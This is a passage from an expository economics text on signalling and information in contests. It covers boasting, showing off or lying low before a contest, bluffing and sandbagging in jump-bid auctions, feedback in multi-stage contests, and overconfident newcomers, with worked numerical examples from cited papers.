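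Boasting can also benefit the sender when the rival doesn't know how much the sender wants to win. Suppose entry is free and the prize is worth 1 to the rival and either 4 or 1 to the sender. Fu and colleagues show that there can be a *separating equilibrium*, in which only the high-value type boasts. With k = 0.5, the rival exerts effort of 0.149 after a boast and 0.25 after silence. The high-value sender expects a payoff of 2.51 from boasting and 2.25 from silence. The low-value sender would expect 0.204 from boasting and 0.25 from silence, so they don't boast. They have less to gain from winning than the high-value type and would lose more often.

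In this example, the penalty must be at least about 0.34 to deter bluffing, but above about 6.7 even the high-value sender would stay silent. The upper limit disappears if the high value is 81/16 (about 5.1) or more. A sender who could prove the high value would expect a payoff of 2.56, slightly more than from boasting, because proof carries no penalty for losing.

With a smaller penalty there can be a *pooling equilibrium*, in which both types boast. Suppose k is 0.2 and the rival thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the sender has the high value. The rival then learns nothing from a boast, but would take silence to mean that the value is low. The low-value sender expects 0.272 from boasting and 0.25 from silence, and the high-value sender also prefers to boast. Both types would do better if nobody could send messages. The low-value sender would then expect 0.342 instead of 0.272, and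 the high-value sender 2.512 instead of 2.492.

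## When it pays to show off or lie low before a contest

A contestant who has no proof of their strength, and whose claims nobody believes, may still be able to demonstrate it by doing something that a weaker contestant would not find worth imitating. For example, a new manager can give a dazzling presentation before competing for a bonus. *Showing Off or Laying Low?* (Denter, Morgan and Sisak, 2018) uses the term "psych-out" for a display that makes a rival try less hard. One of its examples is Barack Obama's keynote address to the 2004 Democratic convention, when he was a little-known candidate for the Senate. His party hoped the speech would scare off strong Republican challengers. The abstract of the journal version (Denter, Morgan and Sisak, 2022) gives the same main results as the working paper.

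Their model adds a display to the earlier lottery contest between an incumbent, whose marginal cost c_I is public, and a newcomer, whose marginal cost c is private. Before the contest, the newcomer can make a display of any size s, which costs c·s and does not affect performance. Displays, like effort, therefore cost less for strong newcomers. The incumbent sees the display and draws conclusions about c, and then both players choose their efforts simultaneously.

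### Whom to resemble

Every newcomer, whatever their true cost of effort, wants the incumbent to believe they are the type it works least hard against. The incumbent works hardest against an equal, so that type can be either the strongest or the weakest.

In the earlier example, where the newcomer's cost is 1 or 2, both types of newcomer would like to look strong to an incumbent with a cost of 1.7 and weak to one with a cost of 1.2.

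Denter and colleagues illustrate this with a swimming race in which the best high-school swimmers face a mystery opponent. If the opponent is Mark Spitz, an Olympic champion long past his prime, he should keep his identity secret, because the others would train harder if they knew they had a chance of beating him. If it is Michael Phelps, he should leak his name to the press, because the others would then see little point in trying.

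In the best-known model of signalling, Michael Spence's 1973 account of education, all workers want employers to think them able. A contestant, however, may want to look weak to a rival.

### When a display is believable

Against an incumbent's effort of x_I, a newcomer with cost c who responds optimally expects a payoff of (1 − √(c·x_I))². Let a be the square root of the incumbent's effort after a display, and b its square root after no display. The gain from the display, before its cost, is (1 − a√c)² − (1 − b√c)². Dividing by c gives the largest display that the newcomer would be willing to make:

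(b − a)·(2/√c − a − b).

If the display lowers the incumbent's effort, b is greater than a and the whole expression falls as c rises. Strong newcomers are therefore willing to make larger displays than weak ones, whether the aim is to look strong or to look weak. If both types want to look strong, a strong newcomer can make a display too large for a weak one to copy. But if both want to look weak, a strong newcomer would be willing to copy any display that a weak one would be willing to make.

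A display can therefore reveal ability only if the incumbent fights a weak newcomer at least as hard as a strong one. As the discussion of ignorance showed, the two efforts are equal when the incumbent's cost is the geometric mean of the newcomer's possible costs. If the strong type's cost is c_L and the weak type's is c_H, the condition is

c_I ≥ √(c_L·c_H).

With newcomer costs of 1 and 2, the dividing line is √2, or about 1.41. Exactly at that line, the incumbent treats both types alike, so a display gains nothing. The table gives the newcomer's expected payoff before subtracting the cost of any display.

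| Incumbent's cost | Incumbent's belief | Newcomer with cost 1 | Newcomer with cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Newcomer is strong | 0.396 | 0.227 |
| 1.7 | Newcomer is weak | 0.382 | 0.211 |
| 1.2 | Newcomer is strong | 0.298 | 0.128 |
| 1.2 | Newcomer is weak | 0.311 | 0.141 |

When the incumbent's cost is 1.7, a weak newcomer would gain 0.0157 by passing for strong. Each unit of display costs a weak newcomer 2, so a display of about 0.008 is enough to deter them from imitating a strong one. The same display costs a strong newcomer 0.008, less than the 0.015 they gain from it. The strong newcomer therefore shows off, and the incumbent correctly infers that a newcomer who doesn't is weak.

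When the incumbent's cost is 1.2, a weak newcomer would gain 0.013 by convincing the incumbent of their weakness. But a strong newcomer would gain 0.014 from the same impression, so the display would have to be at least 0.014 to keep the strong type from copying it. That would cost the weak newcomer 0.028, more than twice what they gain. Nobody makes a display, and the incumbent learns nothing. (If the weak newcomer could prove their cost with documents, they would do so.)

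A strong newcomer thus shows off only if they are better than the incumbent by a large enough margin. If the incumbent's cost is 1.2 and a weak newcomer's is 2, a strong newcomer shows off only if their own cost is below 1.2²/2 = 0.72. Denter and colleagues call this the "Law of Exceptionalism".

### Showing off under pressure

When displays are possible, the strong newcomer gains from making one because the incumbent would otherwise take them for weak. But they may not be better off than if nobody could make a display. Against an incumbent with a cost of 1.7, their expected payoff with displays is 0.3886, after subtracting the cost of their own. Without displays, it would be 0.3879 if the two types were equally likely and 0.3926 if 80 percent of newcomers were strong.

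They can't escape by agreeing to stay silent. Suppose that 80 percent of newcomers are strong and nobody shows off. A weak newcomer who fooled the incumbent into thinking them strong would gain 0.004, so a display of slightly more than 0.002 would not be worth it even if it worked. A strong newcomer would gain almost 0.004 at a cost of 0.002. An incumbent who saw such a display should therefore conclude that the newcomer is strong, so silence by everyone breaks down. Denter and colleagues use this standard rule, known as the intuitive criterion, to select the equilibrium with displays whatever the odds that a newcomer is strong.

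Ifergane and Sela (2017), in *Signaling in Contests*, find the same dividing line in a model where players differ in how much they value the prize, but they add a condition. The strong type will signal if it is rare enough, because a rival who already expects a strong opponent needs no convincing. They have the strong type weigh signalling against the payoff it would get if the rival kept its original beliefs. By that comparison, showing off in the example is worthwhile only if fewer than about 55 percent of newcomers are strong. The two papers differ on what a rival would infer from silence, and real rivals probably would not interpret it as strictly as the intuitive criterion requires.

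### Many levels of ability

With only two types, if the strong newcomer shows off, silence reveals the weak one. With more types, a silent newcomer could be any of several, and the incumbent's response depends on how common each is. Suppose the incumbent's cost is 1.4. A newcomer with a cost of 1 lies low if the only other possible cost is 2, because 1.4 is just below the dividing line. If a cost of 1.5 is equally likely as well, the incumbent expects a silent newcomer to be closer to its own strength and fights harder. The dividing line then falls to about 1.35, so the newcomer with a cost of 1 shows off.

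For a continuous range of costs, Denter and colleagues prove that at most the strongest newcomers show off, and everyone above some threshold cost lies low. To find the threshold, note that the newcomer exactly at it must be indifferent. They need only a negligible display, so the incumbent must exert the same effort against them whether it recognises them or merely knows that they were silent. Taking the square root of each effort and writing z for the threshold,

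√z/(c_I + z) = E[√c]/(c_I + E[c]),

where both averages are over the silent types, those with costs above z. Here are the thresholds when the newcomer's cost is equally likely to be anything between 1 and 2.

| Incumbent's cost | Newcomers who show off | Share of all newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | None | 0% |
| 1.4 | Cost below 1.15 | 15% |
| 1.7 | Cost below 1.56 | 56% |
| 2.0 | All | 100% |

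In the third row, newcomers with costs between 1.56 and 1.7 are stronger than the incumbent but hide their strength. They are so close to the incumbent in strength that revealing it would only make the incumbent try harder. No newcomer shows off to an incumbent with a cost below about 1.28.

The size of the display rises with ability, because each type must deter the type just below from imitating it. Against an incumbent with a cost of 1.7, a newcomer with a cost of 1.3 makes a display of 0.003, and one with a cost of 1 makes a display of 0.014. Denter and colleagues rule out other possible equilibria with fewer displays by assuming that the incumbent attributes an unexpected display to the type most eager to make it.

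### Who gains

A display meant to intimidate the incumbent also benefits the incumbent, which can save effort against a newcomer it would probably lose to. The threshold for displays is also the threshold above which the incumbent prefers to know the newcomer's type. With a cost of 1.7 and two equally likely types, knowing the type is worth 0.0013 to the incumbent. Denter and colleagues also suppose that the incumbent could choose which newcomers reveal themselves. They prove that it would choose the equilibrium threshold, provided that the weakest newcomer's cost is at most twice the strongest's.

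Showing off benefits the incumbent and, in the example with equal odds, the strong newcomer, but not newcomers as a group. The papers' abstracts nevertheless describe it as good for both sides. The weak newcomer's payoff falls from 0.2176 to 0.2111, because not showing off now reveals that they are weak. Averaged over both types, the newcomer's payoff falls from 0.3028 to 0.2998 after deducting the cost of displays, and this loss is larger than the incumbent's gain of 0.0013.

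Displays don't reduce waste here either, because they cost 0.0039 to make and save the two players only 0.0023 on average in the contest itself. A government that regards lobbying as waste would therefore have no reason to welcome them.

### Norms against showing off

Many cultures discourage people from advertising their talent. English speakers talk of cutting down tall poppies, Scandinavians talk of the Law of Jante, and the Japanese have a proverb that the nail that sticks out will be hammered down. Denter and colleagues ask whether such norms might be useful.

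They show that if society wants effort, the equilibrium ability threshold above which newcomers show off is the worst one possible, and that any norm that stops some newcomers above it from showing off raises expected total effort. With two types, this follows from Zhang and Zhou's result on disclosure, because newcomers reveal their strength only to incumbents from whom an organiser would rather conceal it.

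The norm against showing off also makes the result a poorer guide to ability. In the example with an incumbent's cost of 1.7, a strong newcomer beats the incumbent 63.0 percent of the time with displays and 62.3 percent without. A weak newcomer wins 45.9 percent of the time with displays and 46.7 percent without. Overall, the abler player wins 58.5 percent of contests with displays and 57.8 percent without. Denter and colleagues suggest that this is why start-ups in Silicon Valley, which depend on finding exceptional people, tolerate showing off, while schools and firms that promote by seniority do better to discourage it.

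The model offers a possible explanation of the norms but no evidence for it. Denter and colleagues leave open how norms arise and assume that useful ones are more likely to survive. The benefit is also small, about half a percent of total effort in the example. It reaches 4 percent if the newcomer's cost is 1 or 4 and the incumbent's is 3, which still seems little to support a national custom. Sisak, in an opinion article also called *Showing Off or Laying Low?*, writes that workers on average work harder in a firm with such a norm, but this is the model's prediction, not a measurement from firms.

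Overconfidence can reverse the advice. Suppose that weak newcomers wrongly believe they are strong. If they try to show off, they fail, and both they and the incumbent learn the truth. In the extreme case, every weak newcomer is overconfident and the incumbent shares the mistake. An incumbent with a cost of 1.7 then exerts effort of 0.137 against a weak newcomer, who exerts 0.117. After a failed display, these efforts rise to 0.146 and 0.124. If newcomers are equally likely to be weak or strong, average total effort is 0.320 when they can show off and 0.312 when they can't.

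Discouraging displays can still raise effort when newcomers are moderately overconfident. In another example, half of newcomers are strong, and the incumbent correctly accounts for how many weak newcomers think they are strong. Discouraging displays raises effort if these mistaken newcomers are 10 percent of all newcomers, but lowers it if they are 30 percent.

### Displays that also improve performance

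Some displays are also useful work, such as an early market study that may both impress a rival and help the employee who wrote it win the promotion. Denter and colleagues model this by counting each unit of display as κ units of effort in the contest.

If a fraction κ of a newcomer's display carries over into the contest, they can reduce their later effort by that amount, so only the remaining 1 − κ is extra effort. Imitation also takes a weak newcomer less extra effort, so a strong one must make a larger display to deter it. If half of each display carries over, the display needed against an incumbent with a cost of 1.7 doubles from 0.008 to 0.016, but the condition for showing off doesn't change.

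If κ is large, a second motive appears. A strong newcomer can discourage the incumbent, in the way Dixit described, by putting in more effort in advance than they would choose in the simultaneous contest. A weak newcomer would like to commit to less effort, but can't do so through a display because they will be tempted to add more later.

To see when commitment becomes worthwhile, suppose the newcomer puts in effort e entirely through the display. With an incumbent who responds to it, the newcomer expects √(c_I·e) − c·e/κ. At the effort of the simultaneous contest, e = c_I/(c_I + c)², this rises with e only if

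κ > 2c/(c_I + c).

For a newcomer with a cost of 1 facing an incumbent with a cost of 1.7, the limit is 0.74. Denter and colleagues assume that no player's cost is more than twice another's, so the limit is always at least 2/3. Up to 2/3, their conclusions about showing off, total effort and selection all hold with two types. Above 2/3, showing off may become an ordinary first move.

### Giving up part of the prize

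A player can also show off by promising a sacrifice. In 2007, when the British bank Barclays was competing to take over the Dutch bank ABN-AMRO, it promised to invest 20 million euros in the University of Amsterdam's business school if it won. Heijnen and Schoonbeek (2017), in *Signaling in a Rent-Seeking Contest with One-Sided Asymmetric Information*, study such promises by a player who alone knows whether their value for the prize is high or low. The promise costs the player something only if they win, unlike a boast that carries a penalty for losing.

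They find that the outcome depends on the form of the sacrifice. If the player gives up a fixed sum, the types can separate only when the informed player is relatively strong, and the high-value type makes the promise. If the player gives up a percentage of the prize, the types can separate only when the informed player is relatively weak, and the low-value type makes the promise.

The payoff formula suggests why. A player who values the prize at v, has a marginal cost of 1 and faces a rival's effort of x expects a payoff of (√v − √x)². To reduce the rival's effort by a small amount, this player would give up √(v/x) times that amount of the prize's value. Against an effort of 0.25, a player with a value of 4 would give up 0.04 to reduce the rival's effort by 0.01, while a player with a value of 1 would give up 0.02. The high-value player would sacrifice more value, but the low-value player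 would sacrifice a larger percentage of the prize, 2 percent rather than 1 percent. A percentage sacrifice thus gives weak players a believable way to look weak, which they lack in Denter and colleagues' model.

### When both players are unknown

If neither player's strength is public, a newcomer doesn't know whether looking strong will discourage the rival or provoke it. Denter and colleagues report that Katsenos studied this case in 2009 with two players, each either strong or weak, who have the same probability of being strong. In that model, displays reveal which players are strong only if strong players are rare enough.

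With costs of 1 and 2, a strong player who is believed to be strong rather than weak loses 0.029 if the rival is also strong and gains 0.027 if the rival is weak. A weak player's gains and losses are similar in size, but a weak player's displays cost twice as much. If both players can make displays at the same time, displays can separate the types only if the chance that a player is strong is at most √2 − 1, or about 41 percent. This chance matters even with two types because it determines which type of rival is likely to see a display.

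### Why displays fail without noise

Ifergane and Sela also study displays before an all-pay auction and conclude that the informed player's two types never separate. They prove this for a rival who values the prize more than both types or less than both, and argue that it also holds for a rival whose value lies between theirs.

A numerical example covers all three cases. Suppose the informed player values the prize at 4 (strong) or 2 (weak), and every player's marginal cost is 1. The table gives the informed player's expected payoff before any display costs, depending on what the rival believes.

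| Rival's value | Strong, believed strong | Strong, believed weak | Weak, believed weak | Weak, believed strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Each type does at least as well when the rival mistakes it for the other type as when the rival knows the truth, so neither has a reason to put effort into a display that reveals its type. Against a rival with a value of 3, for example, a strong player believed to be weak can win for certain with an effort just above 2, because the rival won't exceed that against a weak opponent. A weak player believed to be strong benefits because the rival then gives up a quarter of the time. *Two-Stage Contests with Private Information* reports the same preferences in noiseless contests, where weak contestants want to appear strong and strong ones want to appear weak.

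In a lottery contest, by contrast, both types want the rival to hold the same belief. One type can be willing to give up more than the other to create that belief, and this difference makes a display informative.

### Animal displays, trash talk and tests

Animals display before fights too. During the mating season, a red deer stag that wants another stag's harem starts a roaring match with him, and the two then decide whether to fight. Denter and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Payne and Pagel on such repeated displays, and a 2016 study by Scheel and colleagues in which octopuses' colour and posture correlated with whether disputes escalated.

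Denter and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations and don't test their model on them. The cases fit the general idea that displays convey strength, but they also fit many other theories. The model's distinctive prediction is that a challenger slightly stronger than the incumbent should not display. Testing this would require measuring both animals' strength independently, even when the challenger never displayed. A display may also prevent a fight altogether, whereas in the model both players always compete and the display only changes how hard they try.

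Trash talk is even harder to interpret. Fu and colleagues mention the boxer Mike Tyson, who publicly declared before a fight that there was "no doubt" he would win, and suggest that such statements may signal strength and discourage an opponent. But we can't tell from a single boast whether the opponent trained less because of it. The data on Tiger Woods don't show whether such signals discourage opponents either. Every golfer already knew how good he was, so any effect he had on rivals did not come from revealing hidden ability.

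A laboratory experiment could assign costs at random and let newcomers buy displays, but it would have to detect fairly small differences. In the main example, a successful display lowers the incumbent's effort by only 6 percent, and laboratory subjects' efforts often vary by far more than that. Wider gaps in ability would make the effect easier to detect. If the newcomer's cost is 1 or 4 and the incumbent's is 3, the incumbent should exert 23 percent less effort against a newcomer who shows off than against one who lies low.

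## Learning and bluffing over several rounds

Rivals who meet repeatedly can judge each other from earlier rounds, without any separate display of strength. A firm that competes fiercely for one contract may find its rival more cautious or more determined the next time. Effort in an early round therefore helps a player win that round and changes the rival's beliefs in the next one.

### Seeming weak and seeming strong

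In *Two-Stage Contests with Private Information*, Kubitz studies two players who compete in two consecutive all-pay auctions. Each is strong or weak and knows only their own type, but sees the other's first-round effort before the second round. Suppose each auction has a prize of 1, the marginal cost of effort is 1/2 for a strong player and 1 for a weak one, and the types are equally likely.

A player's *reputation* is the probability that the rival assigns to that player being strong. In the second auction, a strong player's expected payoff is half the difference between 1 and the lower of the two reputations. A weak player expects half the amount by which their own reputation exceeds the rival's, or nothing if it doesn't. Against a rival with a reputation of 1/2, being taken for strong rather than weak lowers a strong player's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises a weak player's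 from 0 to 0.25. Each type would therefore rather be taken for the other, as with displays before an all-pay auction.

If all strong players made small efforts in the first round, however, a small effort would no longer suggest weakness. In equilibrium the two types randomise over overlapping ranges. Let F be the probability that the rival exerts less than a given effort, f the slope of F, and m' the rate at which reputation rises with effort. A better reputation helps a weak player only if the rival's is lower, and hurts a strong player only if the rival's is higher. For both types to be willing to randomise over the same efforts,

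f + F·m'/2 = 1 and

f − (1 − F)·m'/2 = 1/2.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives m' = 1, so each extra 0.1 of effort raises a player's reputation by 0.1. The first equation then becomes f = 1 − F/2, which determines how often players choose each effort. The table compares the result with a single auction between the same players.

| | Single auction | First of two auctions |
|---|---|---|
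| Weak player's range of efforts | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 1.09 |
| Weak player's average effort | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Strong player's range of efforts | 0.50 to 1.50 | 0.09 to 1.41 |
| Strong player's average effort | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Chance that a weak player beats a strong one | 0 | 9% |

Weak players work harder than they would in a single auction and strong players hold back, which makes the two types harder to tell apart. Strong players benefit from this. Their expected payoff over the two rounds is 0.547, compared with 0.5 from two auctions against unconnected rivals, while weak players' expected payoff is zero in both cases.

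The online appendix to *Two-Stage Contests with Private Information* shows that nobody exerts effort in the first round if only the second has a prize. A weak player could appear strong only by doing something that strong players also do, and strong players won't exert effort just to look strong.

In *Repeated Contests with Asymmetric Information*, Münster (2009) finds that strong players also sometimes hold back in noisy contests when rivals can see their effort. He calls this a *ratchet effect*, the economists' term for good performance now leading to tougher conditions later. Total effort is lower than in two unrelated contests and the contestants are better off, but the prize sometimes goes to someone who values it less. An organiser who wants effort therefore has a reason to change the pairings between rounds.

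### Bold openings

Some contestants do the opposite and open aggressively. In *Costly Signalling in Auctions*, Hörner and Sahuguet (2007) show that an opening bid can serve both purposes. In their model, one bidder opens with either nothing or a fixed *jump bid*. The other must match a jump bid or quit. If nobody quits, the two compete in an all-pay auction, and neither gets the opening bid back.

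In their example, the jump bid is 0.1. The first bidder values the prize at 1/4 with a 10 percent chance, 1/2 with a 10 percent chance, and 1 with an 80 percent chance. The second values it at 3/5 or 3/2 with equal probability. In equilibrium, the first bidder opens with nothing if their value is 1/4 and always jumps if it is 1/2. If it is 1, they jump seven times out of eight and otherwise open with nothing. After a jump, a second bidder with a value of 3/2 always matches and one with a value of 3/5 usually quits, so the second bidder quits 40 percent of the time overall.

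The bidder with a value of 1/2 is *bluffing*. If the second bidder matches the jump, the bluffer bids nothing more and loses. The bluff still has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.1, compared with 0.025 in an auction without opening bids.

The strongest bidder sometimes opens with nothing to look weak, which is called *sandbagging*. A bid of 0.7 is then certain to win, leaving a payoff of 0.3. After a matched jump, only a further bid of 1 is certain to win. Jumping and then bidding nothing further has the same expected payoff, 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the strongest bidder is willing to mix the two openings. If the strongest bidder always jumped, opening with nothing would be taken as a sign of weakness, and the strongest bidder could then open that way and win with a very low bid.

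The seller's expected revenue falls from 0.71 to 0.62, mainly because a successful bluff gives the prize to the bidder who values it less. In another equilibrium nobody jumps, but Hörner and Sahuguet argue that it requires the second bidder to interpret an unexpected jump implausibly. They also note that litigants sandbag by holding back legal arguments until the appeal.

### A challenger with two rivals

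A new politician may face one established opponent in a primary and another in the general election. Catepillán, Figueroa and Lemus (2025), in *Signaling in dynamic contests with heterogeneous rivals*, ask whether such a challenger would rather face two incumbents at once or one after the other. Only the challenger's strength is private. If the contests are sequential, the second incumbent sees who won the first but not how hard anyone tried.

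Suppose again that a strong player has a marginal cost of 1/2, a weak player has a marginal cost of 1, and each contest is an all-pay auction for a prize of 1. If the second incumbent thinks the challenger is strong with probability q, the challenger's expected payoff in the second contest is as follows.

| | Strong incumbent | Weak incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Strong challenger | (1 − q)/2 | 1/2 |
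| Weak challenger | 0 | q/2 |

Only a strong challenger cares what a strong incumbent believes, and only a weak challenger cares what a weak incumbent believes. Winning the first contest is therefore worth 1 plus the difference it makes to the second. Catepillán and colleagues show that the challenger behaves in the first contest as if their marginal cost were

c / (1 + W − D),

where W and D are their expected payoffs in the second contest after a win and a defeat.

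For example, suppose the challenger is equally likely to be strong or weak and meets the strong incumbent first. A weak challenger wants to win to intimidate the weak incumbent later, so they compete as if their marginal cost were 0.77 instead of 1. The strong incumbent expects this and fights harder. The weak challenger wins the first contest 16 percent of the time instead of 12.5 percent, but spends more effort than the extra wins are worth. A strong challenger is also worse off because the incumbent fights harder.

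This table gives the challenger's total expected payoff from both contests.

| Incumbents | Strong challenger, same time | Strong challenger, in turn | Weak challenger, same time | Weak challenger, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, then weak | 0.750 | 0.676 | 0.250 | 0.115 |
| Weak, then strong | 0.750 | 0.669 | 0.250 | 0.179 |
| Both weak | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.508 |
| Both strong | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |

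Catepillán and colleagues prove that a challenger facing two different incumbents always prefers to meet them simultaneously, because no result then comes early enough to serve as a signal. If the incumbents are similar, the challenger may prefer to meet them simultaneously or in turn. A weak challenger gains slightly from meeting two weak incumbents in turn, since the challenger's extra effort discourages the first incumbent as well as the second.

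If the contests must be sequential, the choice of order can reveal the challenger's strength. In the example, a strong challenger would prefer to start with the strong incumbent and a weak challenger with the weak one. But everyone would then recognise the strong challenger, whose total payoff would fall to 0.5. A strong challenger who started with the weak incumbent instead would pass for weak and expect a total payoff of 1. The two types therefore never choose different orders with certainty. If the challenger is probably weak, both types start with the weak incumbent, where a win reveals little and a defeat makes the second incumbent relax. If the challenger is probably strong, both types start with the strong incumbent when their strengths are similar and with the weak incumbent when their strengths are very different. In other cases both types randomise.

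Contestants may also hold back to influence whom they meet next. *Sandbagging*, an article in the *Journal of Sports Economics*, analyses strong players who save effort and lose in the first round to avoid other strong players in the second. This can create a coordination problem, because each player's best choice depends on whether the others are also holding back.

### News of the score

Early results matter even if everyone's strength is known, because they show how close the contest is. Suppose two equal players compete in a rank-order tournament with two stages, and the higher total performance wins a prize of V. If the players learn that the gap after the first stage is d, the usual condition for effort, V·g(0) = c'(x), becomes

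V·g(d) = c'(x),

where g is again the density of the difference in luck, here in the second stage. The leader and the trailing player therefore work equally hard. An extra unit of effort matters only if second-stage luck almost exactly cancels the gap, which is less likely when the gap is large.

If luck is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the prize is 1 and effort x costs x²/2, each player exerts 0.282 if they are level, 0.220 if the gap is 1 and 0.104 if it is 2. Players who don't know the gap respond to the average of g(d) over all possible gaps, and exert 0.199. The average effort with feedback is also 0.199, because the increases when the gap is small offset the decreases when it is large.

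They cancel because marginal cost rises linearly with effort, which makes effort proportional to g(d). If effort costs x³/3, marginal cost rises more and more steeply, so a close race raises effort by less than a large gap lowers it. Feedback then lowers average second-stage effort from 0.447 to 0.434. If effort costs x^1.5/1.5, feedback raises the average from 0.040 to 0.046.

First-stage effort is the same with or without feedback. Slightly more effort in the first stage discourages the rival if the player is ahead, but encourages the rival by narrowing the gap if the player is behind, and the two cases are equally likely. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Goel, Yan and Zeidel, 2025) credits Aoyagi, and Mihm and Schlapp, with finding conditions under which full feedback or none is best for equal players. Ederer's model adds uncertainty about ability, so a good first result may persuade a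 player that further effort will be productive. This can offset the temptation to relax when comfortably ahead.

Goel and colleagues study a two-stage contest without luck, in which the player with the higher total bid wins a prize of 1. Before the second stage, the players may learn each other's first bids exactly or only within some range. In equilibrium, at least one player bids nothing in the first stage, all bids add up to 1 on average, and each player's expected payoff is zero, whatever the feedback rule.

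If the first bids are 0.3 and 0 and both players know this, each then stops bidding with probability 0.3 and otherwise brings their total to a random amount between 0.3 and 1. The leader's total averages 0.545 and the other player's 0.455, for a combined average of 1. The lead makes the trailing player give up more often, but the leader paid 0.3 for it. If the players fail to coordinate and open with 0.3 and 0.2, the first 0.2 of each bid gives neither an advantage. Each then expects to lose 0.2, and the total of all bids averages 1.4.

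Goel and colleagues tested this theory in a preregistered laboratory experiment with four feedback rules. Under one, subjects learned the rival's exact first bid, and under another only who had bid more. The other two rules revealed whether the rival's bid had reached a cutoff. Subjects bid too much under all four rules, by similar amounts, and the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that feedback has no effect on total bids. (This is weaker than evidence that the effect is zero.)

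Other results fit the theory less well. Subjects who had spent more in the first stage tended to bid more in the second, as if to justify spending they couldn't recover, although the value of the prize partly limited this. A rival's lead discouraged bidding only when it was large enough, and by less than predicted.

Private information about the prize's value may also weaken discouragement. Beccuti and Möller (2020), in *Fighting for Lemons*, show that it encourages players who have fallen behind and raises total effort. For instance, a player who loses an early round might suspect that the rival had good reason to fight for the prize. In their model, an organiser who wants effort should give players private, imperfect hints that keep the contest even at every stage.

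### Announcing results in team contests

Parties that compete district by district face a similar question about early results. *Outcome Disclosure and Temporal Refinement in Multi-Battle Team Contests* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies two teams whose members fight separate all-pay battles. The team that wins the most battles gets the prize, and every battle takes place even if one team has already won. A player's incentive depends on the chance that their battle will be decisive.

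Their example has three battles. Team A's player is twice as able as the opponent in the first, equally able in the second and half as able in the third, so Team A wins them with probabilities of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If all three take place at once, the players in the third know only that their battle has a 1/2 chance of being decisive. If earlier results are public, they know whether it is decisive, so they compete for the whole prize half the time and for nothing the other half.

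Chen and colleagues prove that announcing results can change the teams' output but never their expected spending, because spending is proportional to the chance of being decisive and announcements don't change the average chance. Here is the expected total output in the example for a prize of 1, when output x costs a player the amount shown divided by their ability.

| Cost of output | All battles at once | One at a time, with results announced |
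|---|---|---|
| x² | 2.47 | 2.24 |
| x | 1.375 | 1.375 |
| √x | 0.51 | 0.67 |

If producing output x costs x², players who save money in meaningless battles and spend it in decisive ones get less output for it than if they spread it evenly. An organiser who wants output should therefore keep earlier results secret. If each extra unit of output costs less than the one before, the organiser should instead announce earlier results and split the schedule into more rounds.

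In the noisy tournament, by contrast, feedback makes no difference when costs are quadratic. Effort there is proportional to the incentive, while output in these all-pay battles rises only with the square root of the incentive. An organiser therefore can't decide whether to give feedback by looking only at the cost of effort.

### Contestants who overrate themselves

Newcomers may not know their own ability before the first round. Rosen argued in 1986 that this uncertainty weakens early effort because players want to experiment to find out how strong they are, according to *Success, Learning, and Overconfidence in Elimination Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2026). In a 2007 model by Krähmer, players have another reason to hold back, because winning with little effort raises everyone's opinion of their talent more than winning with a lot.

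Santos-Pinto and Sekeris study an overconfident newcomer in a four-player tournament with two semifinals and a final. Each match is a lottery contest in which ability multiplies effort. The other three players are incumbents with an ability of 1. The newcomer's ability is either low or high, and the newcomer overestimates the chance that it is high. The incumbents know the true chance and that the newcomer is mistaken.

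Winning the semifinal can make the mistake larger or smaller. Suppose a newcomer's ability is either 1/2 or 2, and both semifinalists exert the same effort. A high-ability newcomer is then twice as likely to win as a low-ability one.

| True chance of high ability | Newcomer's belief | True chance after a win | Newcomer's belief after a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 18% | 46% |
| 70% | 90% | 82% | 95% |

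In the first row, the error grows from 20 to 28 percentage points because the newcomer takes a lucky win as strong evidence of talent. In the second row, it shrinks to 12 points because the newcomer was already almost certain and could hardly become more so.

Overconfidence makes the newcomer work harder in the final only if the product of the newcomer's two possible abilities is below 1, the incumbents' ability. High ability is then closer in ratio to the incumbent's than low ability is, so an overconfident newcomer expects a closer contest. Suppose the possible abilities are 1/4 and 2, equally likely by the final, with a prize of 1 and a marginal cost of effort of 1. A rational newcomer and an incumbent would each exert 0.191. A newcomer who is 90 percent sure of having high ability exerts 0.210, and the incumbent exerts 0.192. The newcomer's true chance of winning rises from 43 to 45 percent,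 but the extra effort lowers their true expected payoff from 0.242 to 0.240.

If the product is above 1, the overconfident newcomer expects an easy final and puts in less effort than the incumbent. If it is exactly 1, overconfidence doesn't change effort in the final, but it can make an unpromising newcomer work harder than the incumbent in the semifinal. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris prove that overconfidence in this case raises the newcomer's chance of winning the whole contest, and in their simulations this also holds when the product is well away from 1.

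They suggest that this may help explain why overconfident people often reach the top of organisations, and cite Malmendier and Tate's estimate that about 40 percent of chief executives in the Standard & Poor's 1500 index are overconfident. But that figure could have other explanations. For example, overconfident managers may take more risks and so win promotion more often. The result also depends on the form of the contest and on the newcomer's uncertainty. Chen and Santos-Pinto's 2025 model uses a different contest success function and has no uncertainty about ability, and in it the overconfident player always exerts less effort in the final than a rational rival.
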